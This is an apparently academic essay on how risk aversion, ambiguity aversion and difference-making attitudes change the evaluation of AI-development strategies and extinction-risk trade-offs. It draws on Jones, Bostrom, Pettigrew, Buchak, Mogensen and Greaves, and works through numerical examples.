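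Lowering the discount rate can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk. With γ = 2, a singularity and no medical progress, lowering it by about 1.5 percentage points cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, and that risk approaches zero as the effective discount rate does. With the death rate halved, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The 91% assumes that births stay constant as a share of the population, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones also considers a world in which a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. There, a planner who does not discount the future accepts a risk of up to 50%. Both the 91% and the 50% depend on counting a larger population as a gain, which people who don't think that more lives make a better world would reject.

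These figures come from the November 2023 working paper version of *The AI Dilemma*, which Jones (2024) published in *American Economic Review: Insights*. His slides for a 2025 talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, give the acceptable risk as 33% under log utility, 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3, and 25% even at γ = 3 if AI halves mortality. The working paper's figure for γ = 2 is slightly higher, at 4% to 5%, but the pattern is the same.

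### When the risk can fall

Jones's planner can use AI or refuse it but can't make it safer. The paper that accompanies the talk, Jones (2025), adds the option of spending on safety. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. The baseline sets γ at 2 and the extinction risk at 1% over the next decade, and assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would cut that risk only to 0.75%. Even so, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety throughout the decade. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages about 8% of GDP, though in a third of them it is zero because the risk is too small or spending reduces it too little. Neither the baseline nor the simulations count future generations.

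A pause can also reduce risk. Houlden considers an AI that brings 30% growth at a 1% annual risk, and a six-month pause that cuts the annual risk by 5% or 10% of its level. The pause is worthwhile only when utility has low curvature and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut. More cautious planners gain less from a pause because they intend to run the AI for only a few years, so a slightly lower annual risk helps them little.

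Houlden also corrects an assumption that makes AI look better in Jones's model, which is that growth stops completely when the AI is off. If the economy instead grows by 2% a year without the AI, the best period of use under nearly logarithmic utility falls from 37 years to 15 in one case.

### Risk aversion about years of life

Bostrom applies curvature to years of life, which Jones does not. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them at once on tails. Health economists measuring such preferences typically find that utility rises with length of life raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. Bostrom's main case uses 0.74, which corresponds to γ = 0.26. A person with this attitude accepts the coin flip only if heads multiplies their remaining life by more than about 2.55.

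As aversion to bad outcomes grows, immediate launch is the best choice in fewer cases, the best waits get longer, and the risk at launch falls modestly. For example, using Bostrom's formulas, suppose that launching now carries a 50% risk, that safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, and that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, with future years discounted at 3%. A risk-neutral planner waits 6.7 years and launches at a risk of about 25%. A risk-averse planner with γ = 0.26 waits about 8.4 years and launches at about 21%.

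That change is small beside the fall from 33% to 4% in Jones's model, mainly because the curvature is so mild. At γ = 0.26 utility has no ceiling, so a life of 1,400 years is still about 14 times as good as one of 40 years, compared with 35 times for a risk-neutral person. In Bostrom's simplest choice, between launching now and never launching, the acceptable risk falls only from 97% to 93%. His planner can also wait for the risk to fall, so some of the extra caution leads to a longer delay. In Jones's model the only way to be more careful is to use AI less.

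Bostrom also tries an exponential utility function, which does have a ceiling, and calibrates it to match the main case at his assumed prize size. The resulting timelines are broadly similar. When the prize is much larger, the exponential function can imply significantly more caution, because the ceiling limits how much utility a larger prize can add. Infinite wealth matters little to Jones's planner for the same reason.

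These results don't show how curved humanity's utility function should be. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) use the same family of utility functions as Jones and prefer a γ above 1, but they point out that γ sets both how willing people are to shift consumption between years and how much extinction risk humanity will accept. Someone could be relaxed about uneven income and still refuse to gamble with everyone's life. Jones notes that his planner treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, while many people feel that the second is worse. Taking that feeling into account would lower his cutoffs for acceptable extinction risk.

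### The worked example for an outcome-averse actor

Risk-weighting avoids the double use of γ because it does not change the value of each future. With squared probabilities, a different option ranks first in the worked example.

| Strategy | Risk-neutral score | Outcome-averse score |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental deployment | 45 | 30 |
| Coordinated slowdown | 42.5 | 28.75 |
| Racing (and early deployment) | 50 | 25 |
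| Pivotal act | 40 | 17.5 |
| Standing aside | 20 | 10 |

Racing drops from first place to third because it scores 0 in the two states where alignment is hard, and those states now carry three quarters of the weight instead of half. Incremental deployment is the only strategy that never scores 0. The pivotal act and standing aside remain at the bottom.

Racing loses first place with only mild risk aversion. If the risk function is p raised to some power, incremental deployment overtakes racing at a power of about 1.4, well below the 2 used in the table. The result doesn't depend on risk-weighting either. Taking the square root of every payoff and then averaging, as in the older account of risk aversion, gives the same order.

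The preference for caution still depends on how likely alignment is to be easy. With squared probabilities, racing is best only if that likelihood is above about 59%, up from 41% for a risk-neutral actor. The slowdown is best below about 43%, and incremental deployment is best in between. The highest chance of hard alignment at which racing is still the best choice therefore falls from about 59% to 41%.

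Even 41% is far above the few per cent that Jones's planner accepts when γ is 2 or 3 and AI does not lengthen lives. Much of the gap comes from a difference in the available alternatives. Jones's planner can refuse AI for everyone, and then faces no extinction risk. In the worked example, the actor controls only its own conduct, and if alignment is hard, standing aside also ends in catastrophe. Outcome aversion counts against racing only to the extent that another strategy makes the bad states less bad.

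Incremental deployment's lead over the slowdown is also small. It depends on incremental deployment's score of 10 when alignment is hard and rivals refuse to cooperate, a result that has seven sixteenths of the weight. If that score were 7, the slowdown would rank first.

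## Can aversion to bad outcomes favour the riskier strategy?

In the worked example, a permanent catastrophe such as extinction scores 0, and no outcome scores lower. But some futures may be worse than extinction, such as a tyranny that lasts for millions of years or a civilisation that contains suffering on a vast scale. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) considers extinction and astronomical suffering together, partly because measures that reduce one risk may increase the other.

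Outcome risk aversion gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, so it favours preventing extinction only if survival doesn't bring a chance of something worse. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and survival is equally likely to lead to a future worth 100 or one worth −50. Survival has a mean value of 25, so a risk-neutral person prefers it. A risk-averse person who squares the probability of the better future values survival at −50 + 0.25 × 150 = −12.5, and so would prefer extinction.

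Even this person wouldn't welcome every increase in extinction risk. If the chance of extinction rises from zero to 10%, and the good and bad futures each lose five percentage points, the risk-weighted value falls from −12.5 to about −14.6, because squaring makes the good future lose a larger share of its weight than the bad one. This person prefers the gamble to certain survival only if the chance of extinction exceeds two thirds.

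### Pettigrew's argument

Longtermism is the view that the most urgent priorities are those that make humanity's future long and good. Its supporters usually argue that reducing extinction risk has enormous expected value. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) accepts their view of what makes a future good and asks what follows if the chooser is risk-averse. His model has four futures, each valued in years of extremely happy human life.

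| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The largest value represents ten billion people living for a billion years. A donor can support the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, or the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity and raises that chance by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures change in proportion. The Happy Future Fund is easily the better choice for a risk-neutral donor, because it adds about a billion happy life-years in expectation.

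Now suppose the donor raises probabilities to the power 1.5, which is milder than the squaring in the worked example. Such a person would swap an even chance of seeing 100 new bird species for a certain 35 or so. The weight on the long happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable one rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future now gets nearly five times as much weight as the happy one, although the happy one is 100 times as likely. The Quiet End Foundation scores highest, and the Happy Future Fund scores lower than doing nothing.

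Pettigrew builds the argument on four premises:

1. The morally right choice is the one that the correct decision theory recommends, using some inputs from the chooser and some from morality.
2. The correct decision theory is risk-weighted expected utility, the rule behind the outcome-averse scores in the worked example.
3. The chooser supplies the probabilities and the risk attitude, provided both are reasonable, and morality supplies the values of the outcomes.
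4. On present evidence, a moderately risk-averse chooser then gets the highest score by supporting the Quiet End Foundation.

So a moderately risk-averse person ought to support the foundation. In a stronger version of the argument, the chooser must use a blend of the risk attitudes of everyone affected, with extra weight on the cautious ones. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so the conclusion applies even to a risk-neutral donor. To support this step, Pettigrew imagines a lead climber roped to a group of eight who must decide, without consulting them, whether to risk a dangerous stretch. Five of the group would go on and three would turn back, and Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back.

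Pettigrew doesn't endorse the conclusion about extinction. He expects many readers to treat the argument as a reductio, rejecting a starting assumption because it leads to an absurd result. They might reject the longtermists' account of a good future or their consequentialism, the view that only the goodness of outcomes makes actions right. He says he doesn't know which lesson to draw, and he hopes nobody will redirect their giving because of the paper.

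According to Pettigrew, the result holds at the power 1.5 whatever the starting risk of extinction, but fails if the long happy future is more than about 2.5 times as good as he assumed. It also depends on the chance of long misery, which nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten. If that chance is below about one in 100 million instead of one in 10 million, even a donor who squares probabilities should support the Happy Future Fund, because the extra chance of a mediocre future outweighs the extra chance of a miserable one.

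### Insurance and lottery tickets

Buchak, who developed the risk-weighted theory that Pettigrew uses, gives seemingly opposite advice about charity. Suppose the world may suffer a disaster worth −100 or enjoy a triumph worth 100, and any other outcome is worth 0. Three programmes each add 1 to the expected value. Existential insurance, such as a campaign against nuclear weapons, cuts the chance of the disaster by one percentage point. An existential lottery ticket, such as a plan to settle Mars, raises the chance of the triumph by one percentage point. A steady programme, such as handing out malaria nets, adds slightly more than 1 if neither extreme happens.

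A risk-averse giver prefers the insurance, then the steady programme, then the lottery ticket. For example, if the disaster and the triumph each start with a 5% chance, squaring the probabilities makes the insurance worth about 1.9, the steady programme 1.0 and the ticket 0.1.

Ambiguity aversion changes this order. Suppose the giver doesn't know whether the insurance will cut the risk by half a point or by a point and a half. In Buchak's model, an ambiguity-averse giver calculates the expected value for each case and gives more weight to the lower one, and so prefers the steady programme to both the insurance and the ticket. A giver averse to both risk and ambiguity ranks the ticket last and chooses between the other two according to which aversion is stronger. Risk attitude alone never puts the steady programme first when all three have the same expected value.

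The two philosophers disagree mainly about which outcome is worst. If it is extinction, preventing extinction is a form of insurance. In Pettigrew's model, extinction is close to neutral, and preventing it is a gamble that makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, though the very bad ones remain unlikely.

### Whose risk attitude should count?

Suppose an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle, while ice would leave mild or moderate pain in either case. Buchak thinks that someone who doesn't know the acquaintance's attitude to risk should choose the ice. More generally, she thinks people choosing for others should use those others' risk attitudes, or the most cautious reasonable attitude if they don't know them, so she rejects the premise that choosers may use their own. She argues on these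 grounds in *Weighing the risks of climate change* that climate policy should put more weight on its worse possible consequences, while still giving some weight to the better ones. She suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. Squaring probabilities makes the ratio three to one, which is within that limit.

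In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) denies that this principle can guide choices about humanity's survival. Part of the difficulty appears even with a fixed group of people. In an example from an earlier version of the paper (Mogensen 2022), two people each have a well-being of 5, and a coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both square the probability of the better outcome, so each values the flip at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 and would refuse it. Yet the flip raises their total from 10 to 11 however the coin lands. Pettigrew's method blends their risk attitudes and applies the blend to the total, which involves no risk, so it recommends flipping. Mogensen objects that a rule based on respect for people's risk attitudes can't override what they all want.

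Pettigrew (2023), in *Utilitarianism and risk*, replies that the chooser owes people a justification for the risk attitude, not for the decision itself. Utilitarianism sets the goal, the greatest total well-being, but not the risk attitude to use in pursuing it, which the people affected can reasonably settle. They may still dislike the decision, because each of them considered their own well-being while the chooser considered the total. Mogensen answers that if producing good outcomes is the only moral aim, and no risk attitude serves it better than another, the chooser has no obligation to adopt other people's attitude. The obligation would have to come from a separate duty of respect, and he thinks any convincing duty of that kind would also rule out the coin flip.

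The second difficulty is that choices about extinction change who will exist. To respect someone's risk attitude, a chooser needs to know what the gamble is worth to that person, but a person who is never born in some of the outcomes has no level of well-being there to include. Mogensen considers three ways out:

- **Count only people who are certain to exist.** Future people's risk attitudes then hardly matter.
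- **Give non-existence a well-being of zero.** He finds this incredible, because people who don't exist have no level of anything.
- **Score each possible population separately, then risk-weight across populations.** In one of his examples, this lowers a gamble's score from 6.67 to 4.56 merely because one outcome gains an extra person with a life worth living.

He concludes that the cautious attitudes of future people give consequentialists no reason to favour extinction. This removes the support for Pettigrew's stronger argument, but it doesn't affect people who are themselves risk-averse.

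Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object to both arguments. They see little reason to adopt other people's risk attitudes unless one is their legal or elected representative. They suggest that the lead climber should turn back because people generally shouldn't expose others to serious harm without consent. They also point out that a choice can affect the risk attitudes themselves. For example, parents might choose between a pleasant suburb, where their child would grow up cautious, and a slightly less pleasant city, where a different child would grow up bold. Each child would have an even chance of a happy or an unhappy life. If the parents judge each gamble by the attitude of the child who would face it, the city ranks higher, although its outcomes are slightly worse.

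Their other objection is that extinction is only one way to avoid a long miserable future, and that directly reducing threats such as permanent totalitarianism may work better. For any cut in the chance of long misery, it is better to shift that probability to happy or mediocre futures than to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. Pettigrew's calculations partly support their view. If the two charities also improve whatever future there is, a mildly risk-averse donor soon prefers the Happy Future Fund, although a more risk-averse one can still prefer the Quiet End Foundation.

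### Which disaster does an AI strategy risk?

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention rushing towards advanced AI among the realistic ways of hastening extinction. They argue that it would also make a long miserable future more likely, because AI might take power from humanity without killing everyone. Fear of a miserable future is therefore not a general reason to race, though it can be one if the actor thinks a slowdown would let a terrible regime win.

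In an invented example, a good future is worth 100, extinction 0, and permanent rule by a terrible regime −100. A slowdown has an 80% chance of ending well and a 20% chance that the regime cheats and takes over. A race has a 55% chance of ending well and a 45% chance of extinction. The slowdown has the higher mean, 60 against 55, but a risk-averse actor who uses squared probabilities prefers the race, 30.25 to 28, because it rules out the regime.

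The next table gives the highest extinction risk at which racing is still the better choice in this example.

| Chance that the regime wins during a slowdown | Highest extinction risk, risk-neutral | Highest extinction risk, squared probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | 21% |
| 20% | 40% | 47% |
| 30% | 60% | any |

When the chances of both disasters are small, squaring roughly doubles the weight of each, so risk attitude hardly affects the answer. The regime's chance of winning matters far more. If that chance is 30%, the risk-averse actor would prefer certain extinction to the slowdown.

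An actor who fears its own side's power ranks the strategies differently. The race example above assumes that if humanity survives, the winner governs well. If one percentage point of probability moves from the good future to permanent tyranny by the winner, the race's outcome-averse score falls from 30.25 to about 27.2, and the slowdown is ahead again. If the single actor's rule after a successful pivotal act under hard alignment were worth −50 in the worked example instead of 60, the pivotal act's outcome-averse score would also fall, from 17.5 to about −15.6, well below standing aside.

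Risk-weighting can also weaken a common argument for slowing down, that time brings new options. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two planets that will both become utopias (with a 70% chance) or both become dystopias. Each utopia is worth 100, each dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. A person who squares probabilities thinks this gamble isn't worth taking on either planet. Humanity could end itself now, or wait for technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilisation on the other planet as well. Waiting scores −15.5 and acting now scores −2, although waiting seems better. The new option halves the chances of both a utopia and a dystopia on the other planet, but squaring then cuts the utopia's weight by three quarters and the dystopia's by less than half. Anyone who thinks waiting is plainly right here has a reason to doubt the risk-weighted theory.

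The ranking of racing and slowing down therefore depends heavily on evidence about outcomes worse than extinction. A regime that would collapse after 50 years is much less bad than a permanent one, so it matters whether AI would let rulers do without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. It also matters whether an AI that escaped control would kill people or keep them in misery, because misery would replace racing's 0 with a far lower value.

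The most useful number is how much racing reduces the total chance of lasting tyranny. Racing doesn't reduce it to zero, since the rival may win and the actor may abuse its own victory. With the values above, a risk-neutral actor should race only if the extinction risk is less than twice that reduction. If the chance of tyranny is 20% under a slowdown and 15% under a race, the limit is 10%, and almost the same for an actor who squares probabilities. Good inspections would lower the 20%, and firm legal limits on the winner would lower the 15%.

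## What changes when people are averse to risk in the difference they make?

Someone averse to risk in the difference they make judges a strategy by how much better it does in each state than standing aside would. The next table shows these differences for the worked example and the scores calculated from them.

| Strategy | Easy, rivals would join | Easy, rivals would not | Hard, rivals would join | Hard, rivals would not | Outcome-averse score | Difference-making score |
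|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental deployment | +40 | +20 | +30 | +10 | 30 | 18.75 |
| Racing (and early deployment) | +60 | +60 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 15 |
| Coordinated slowdown | +25 | 0 | +65 | 0 | 28.75 | 8.75 |
| Standing aside | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Pivotal act | +60 | −40 | +60 | 0 | 17.5 | −2.5 |

Incremental deployment comes first on both scores. Racing and the slowdown swap places, and so do standing aside and the pivotal act.

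Incremental deployment stays ahead because it is the only strategy that improves on standing aside in all four states. It overtakes racing once the actor raises probabilities to a power of about 1.5, close to the 1.4 required under outcome aversion.

Racing moves up the ranking because its two catastrophic outcomes no longer count against it. If alignment is hard, rivals would have lost control of their own AI anyway, so a racer that ends the world scores zero, as it would have by doing nothing.

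An actor averse to risk in the difference they make doesn't credit the slowdown with results it didn't cause. When alignment is easy and rivals refuse to join, the world is worth 40, and an outcome-averse actor counts that in the slowdown's favour. But rivals would have produced the same 40 if the actor had done nothing. Joining a slowdown that others reject changes nothing. Racing also changes nothing half the time, but when it helps, it adds 60 in both states, while a successful slowdown adds 25 in one state and 65 in the other.

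Aversion to risk in the difference one makes almost eliminates the range in which the slowdown ranks first. With squared probabilities, an actor averse to risk in outcomes ranks the slowdown first whenever the chance of easy alignment is below about 43%, but an actor averse to risk in the difference they make does so only below about 5%. The point at which racing overtakes incremental deployment hardly changes (57% instead of 59%).

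The pivotal act improves on standing aside by 20 on average, but it ranks last because of the state in which alignment is easy and rivals fight back. In that state, the act turns a tolerable world into a catastrophe, and this loss of 40 gets seven sixteenths of the weight. All these scores assume that a rival's controlled AI is worth 40. If it were worth less, the baseline would be lower in the two states where alignment is easy, and most of the differences there would change.

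### Two meanings of making a difference

Greaves and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "making a difference". In one of their examples, a child is drowning, there is room for only one rescuer, and Abdullah is better placed than Jacinta. Jacinta wants to be the one who saves the child, so she jumps in first. This increases her direct causal impact but makes the rescue less likely to go well.

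The other meaning is the comparison with doing nothing, which Greaves and colleagues call outcome comparison. By that measure, Jacinta does more good by staying on the bank. In a talk on the paper, Greaves and colleagues apply the point to careers. An animal lover may help more animals by working in banking and donating half the salary, enough to pay three shelter workers, than by working at the shelter. A laboratory that hurries in order to be the one that builds safe AI, when an equally careful rival would otherwise build it, is thinking like Jacinta.

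The worked example uses outcome comparison, which also has an odd implication. Suppose Jon can join a rescue after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, he will save six people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. Someone who always prefers to make a bigger difference would hope for the severe landslide. AI safety researchers could similarly find themselves hoping that AI turns out to be dangerous enough for their work to matter. Greaves and colleagues don't press this objection hard, because Jon can't choose how severe the landslide is. If he could, preventing the severe one would count as part of the difference he made.

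### Preferring a worse gamble

Risk aversion makes this a practical problem. Suppose Mustafa has $1,000 to give and two health charities to choose from, each with a 50% chance of doing no lasting good. Splitting the money cuts the chance of achieving nothing to perhaps 25%, but giving it all to the slightly better charity has a higher expected value. Greaves and colleagues think that aversion to risk in how the world turns out doesn't generally support splitting, so people drawn to it are probably worried about their own contribution. Buchak is more sympathetic to splitting and argues that risk aversion and ambiguity aversion can each give good reason for it.

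Greaves and colleagues show what this attitude can lead to with a case they call "Swap and sweeten", in which a fair coin decides how good the world will be.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |
| C | 10 | 20 |

A and C both give an even chance of 10 or 20, so anyone who cares only about the state of the world should be indifferent between them. If x is above zero, B is at least as good as C whichever way the coin lands, and better after tails. So B should also rank above A, and it stochastically dominates A.

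Compared with doing nothing, A adds 10 for certain, while B adds nothing after heads and 20 + x after tails. If x is small, anyone averse to risk in the difference they make will choose A.

How small x must be depends on the degree of aversion. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the difference they make. A then has an expected utility of √10, and B has half of √(20 + x). These are equal when x is 20, so the person chooses A for every x below 20. (The 2022 working paper puts this limit at 2.5, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Squaring the probabilities instead also gives a limit of 20. With x at 19, such a person would choose an even chance of 10 or 20 over an even chance of 10 or 39. The argument, which Greaves and colleagues published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, doesn't depend on the exact limit, because any limit above zero means choosing a dominated gamble.

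The difference-making actor in the worked example makes the same mistake. Sorted from worst to best, the pivotal act's payoffs are 0, 0, 60 and 100, and standing aside's are 0, 0, 40 and 40. The pivotal act has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching 60 or 100. Yet the actor prefers to stand aside, because the two options have their good and bad results in different states.

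Many people would refuse a pivotal act for other reasons, such as a duty not to start a war, and Greaves and colleagues leave room for moral reasons other than benevolence. But such a duty would apply equally to a risk-neutral person. Aversion to risk in the difference one makes is a poor substitute for it, because it would also lead someone to reject a harmless plan whose successes happened to fall in the wrong states of the world.

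### When everyone plays safe

The second problem appears when several people share this attitude. In a case called "Anticorrelated altruistic risks", Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives for certain but does harm equal to losing x lives. The risky project has an equal chance of saving four lives or none, and the two risky projects are linked so that exactly one succeeds.

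If Rio and Renzo both choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives. If both choose the safe one, they save 4 − 2x, which is certainly worse. But each considers only their own contribution, which for the risky project is a coin flip between saving four lives and none. If they square probabilities, each values the risky project at 0.25 × 4 = 1, and so prefers the safe one as long as x is below 1. Together they could lose almost half of the benefit, even though both are sure that choosing the risky project together would be better.

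Suppose one foundation could fund an AI project that helps only if governments cooperate, and another could fund one that helps only if they don't. Funding both projects would be sure to help, but each foundation, averse to the risk of making no difference, might instead choose a project that does a little good in either case.

Greaves and colleagues call this collective defeat of goodness. It occurs when everyone agrees on the probabilities, but every Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone) gives the group a worse result than another set of choices would have, meaning that the alternative is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Benevolent people also often fail to get what they want because they guess wrongly about each other's plans or disagree about the facts, but the definition excludes those failures.

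Risk-neutral people with shared values can't fall into this trap. They all give the same expected value to each combination of choices, so nobody has a reason to depart from the combination with the highest expected value. That combination is therefore an equilibrium, and no other combination available to the group is certain to do better.

The contrast between caring about the world and caring about one's own difference has an exception. People who care about the total number of lives saved, and not about personal credit, can still leave the group worse off if their attitudes to risk differ. Suppose Hong is averse to risk in that total and Liu is risk-neutral. If both do A, they save 50 lives or 150, depending on a coin. Hong can make the total nearly certain by switching to B, though this lowers the average slightly. Liu can raise the average slightly by switching to B, though this widens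 the spread. Each therefore has a reason to switch whatever the other does. If both switch, the changes to the spread cancel out and a small loss remains, so they save slightly fewer lives than if both had done A, however the coin lands.

Greaves and colleagues allow that true benevolence may require one particular degree of risk aversion, or that Hong and Liu may merely have failed to coordinate, as people with different beliefs do. Rio and Renzo's case is worse, because they have exactly the same attitude to risk and it is still self-defeating.

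A group can avoid this problem if its members care about the difference they make together. Rio and Renzo would then both choose the risky project. But it's hard to say why the group should include only the two of them, and the more people it includes, the closer the attitude comes to ordinary concern for the world.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown probabilities, can also apply either to the difference a person makes or to the overall outcome. Greaves and colleagues give the example of Catalina, who wants influence over the next government and can build ties with its two main parties only before the election. If Catalina dislikes ambiguity in her own contribution, she will cultivate both parties, so that her influence is the same whoever wins. If she dislikes ambiguity in how the country fares, she will concentrate on the party likely to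 govern worse, since her influence there would do the most to narrow the gap between the two possible outcomes.

In this model, a person starts with a range of probabilities and finds an option's highest and lowest expected values within that range. The option's score is a weighted average of the two, with weight α on the lowest. A person with α above 0.5 is pessimistic, giving more weight to the lowest value than to the highest.

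Unlike risk aversion, ambiguity aversion about the difference one makes needn't lead to dominated choices. If B dominates A under every probability in the range, the person will choose B. But collective defeat remains possible. Suppose one urn has 50 red and 50 black balls and another has an unknown mixture. Bussaba bets on black and Rochana on red. A win with the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win with the unknown urn saves 10.5. If both bet on the unknown urn, one of them is certain to win, saving 10.5 lives. But if each thinks the chance of winning there is between 40% and 60%, each prefers the known urn when α is above about 0.62.

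In the worked example, the model's recommendation depends on which ambiguity the actor dislikes. Suppose the actor knows only that the chance of easy alignment is between 30% and 70%, and sets α at 0.8.

| Strategy | Range of expected outcomes | Score | Range of expected differences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 30 to 70 | 38 | 18 to 42 | 22.8 |
| Incremental deployment | 35 to 55 | 39 | 23 to 27 | 23.8 |
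| Coordinated slowdown | 38.5 to 46.5 | 40.1 | 18.5 to 26.5 | 20.1 |

An actor who dislikes ambiguity in the outcome ranks the slowdown first, because the slowdown's value depends least on how hard alignment is. If the actor instead dislikes ambiguity in its own contribution, it ranks incremental deployment first, because small steps improve on standing aside by about the same amount whether alignment is at its easiest or its hardest. The margins are narrow, and a less pessimistic actor, with α below about 0.73, would choose racing on both measures.

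### What the attitudes do to efforts against extinction

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), by Laura Duffy, applies several of these attitudes to charitable projects and tests how far the recommendations change. Two of the projects aim to reduce existential risk. The "risky" one has a larger expected benefit than the "conservative" one, but it is less likely to have any effect and more likely to make things worse. In the long-term version of the model, the effects of either project last between 10,000 and 100,000 years.

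The scores are orders of magnitude per $1,000. Under expected value, a score of 5.0 means 100,000 years of healthy life, and 1.3 means about 20. A minus sign means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between rules, so scores are best compared within the same rule.

| Rule | Risky project | Conservative project | Malaria nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 5.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
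| Outcome risk aversion | 4.3 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| Outcome risk aversion and ambiguity aversion | −4.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Mild ambiguity aversion about one's difference | 3.7 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Stronger ambiguity aversion about one's difference | −5.1 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Difference-making risk aversion | −5.3 | −3.8 | 1.2 |

Outcome risk aversion leaves the order unchanged. Mild ambiguity aversion puts the conservative project ahead, and stronger ambiguity aversion makes the risky one worse than doing nothing. Under difference-making risk aversion, both projects fall below zero and malaria nets rank far above them.

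Under the ambiguity rules, a project gets credit for lowering the probability of a catastrophe. Under the difference-making rule, which Duffy devised with a colleague, Hayley Clatterbuck, it gets credit only if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. A small donation is extremely unlikely to do that, even if the danger is great. A donor can think that AI has an even chance of killing everyone and still be nearly certain that their $1,000 will not change the result.

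Both projects score below zero because each has some chance of causing a catastrophe, and the rule overweights that chance and underweights the chance of preventing one. A project that could only help or do nothing would never score below zero under this rule. AI safety work plausibly carries the same risk, since research meant to make systems safer can also make them more capable, and specialists disagree about which projects do so.

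Even mild aversion produces this result. A risk-neutral person choosing between saving 10 people for certain and a gamble that might save 1,000 takes the gamble if its chance of success is above 1%. According to Rethink Priorities, someone who would insist on at least 3% should reject every existential-risk project in the model. An actor who squares probabilities, as in the worked example, would insist on 10%.

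Duffy acknowledges that many of the report's inputs are guesses. The report also uses a simple model of existential risk and considers a small gift at a single moment. A leading AI company's choices, by contrast, may well decide the outcome. In the worked example, every active strategy changes the result in at least half of the states. The company therefore has less reason than a small donor to fear wasting its effort, and more reason to fear doing harm.

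### Can the attitude be defended?

Greaves and colleagues suspect that people dislike risk in the difference they make because they want their lives to be meaningful. A donor whose gift saves children from malaria has done something significant, while a donor to research on extinction risk has very probably given up money for nothing. But they argue that if the meaning is supposed to come from benevolence, a preference that works against benevolence is a strange way to get it.

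Defenders reply that people apply the same standard to others. Suppose a philanthropist who thinks there is a 1% chance that insects can feel anything moves millions of dollars from feeding malnourished children to improving conditions on insect farms. Many onlookers would protest that the money will almost certainly achieve nothing, even though the meaning of their own lives isn't at stake. It would also seem a tragic waste if humanity devoted all its resources to preventing an AI catastrophe that was never going to happen.

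These cases suggest that a whole community can have this worry. A community that is averse to risk in the difference its members make together also avoids the trap that caught Rio and Renzo. But it would still choose A over B in "Swap and sweeten", because the agent in that case need not be a single person.

Another defence is that what a person actually causes matters morally. Most people blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than an equally drunk driver who gets home safely by luck. If good deeds work the same way, that is some reason to choose A in "Swap and sweeten". After heads, B leaves the world in a fairly good state, but the agent did nothing to cause that. Others think that improvement is valuable in itself, just as a life that gets steadily better can seem better than one that declines, even if both contain the same amount of happiness. Both ideas are controversial, and many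 utilitarians reject them.

A more practical defence is that focusing on the difference one makes is a useful rule of thumb for improving the world. People usually know far more about what a project will add than about how good everything else is, so they may do better by concentrating on what they know. But the rule can lead them to choose a dominated gamble when the same factor determines both how well the action works and how good the world would have been without it. In "Swap and sweeten", B dominates A only if the world without the agent is better after heads than after tails, by at least 10 and at most 10 + x.

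Such a link is unlikely for a donor choosing between malaria nets and another health charity, but almost unavoidable for an AI company, because the difficulty of alignment determines both what happens if the company stands aside and how well its own strategy works. The rule of thumb is therefore a poor guide to the strategies compared here. It may not be fully reliable for the donor either. Christian Tarsney argues that if people are unsure enough about how good the rest of the world is, the option with the higher expected value will almost always dominate the safer one, even without such a link.

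### Changing the baseline

In *Better difference-making views* (2024), Michael St. Jules sympathises with the attitude but objects to its usual form, which compares each action with doing nothing. Someone who judges actions by their consequences has no reason to treat doing nothing as special, and the usual form also encourages inaction. Suppose that acting and not acting each carry a 50% chance of setting off a tornado through a long chain of accidents, but in different states of the world. A person averse to risk in the difference they make gives more weight to the tornado they might cause than to the one they might prevent, so they do nothing, even if acting would make the damage slightly smaller. Almost any action changes which distant accidents happen in this way.

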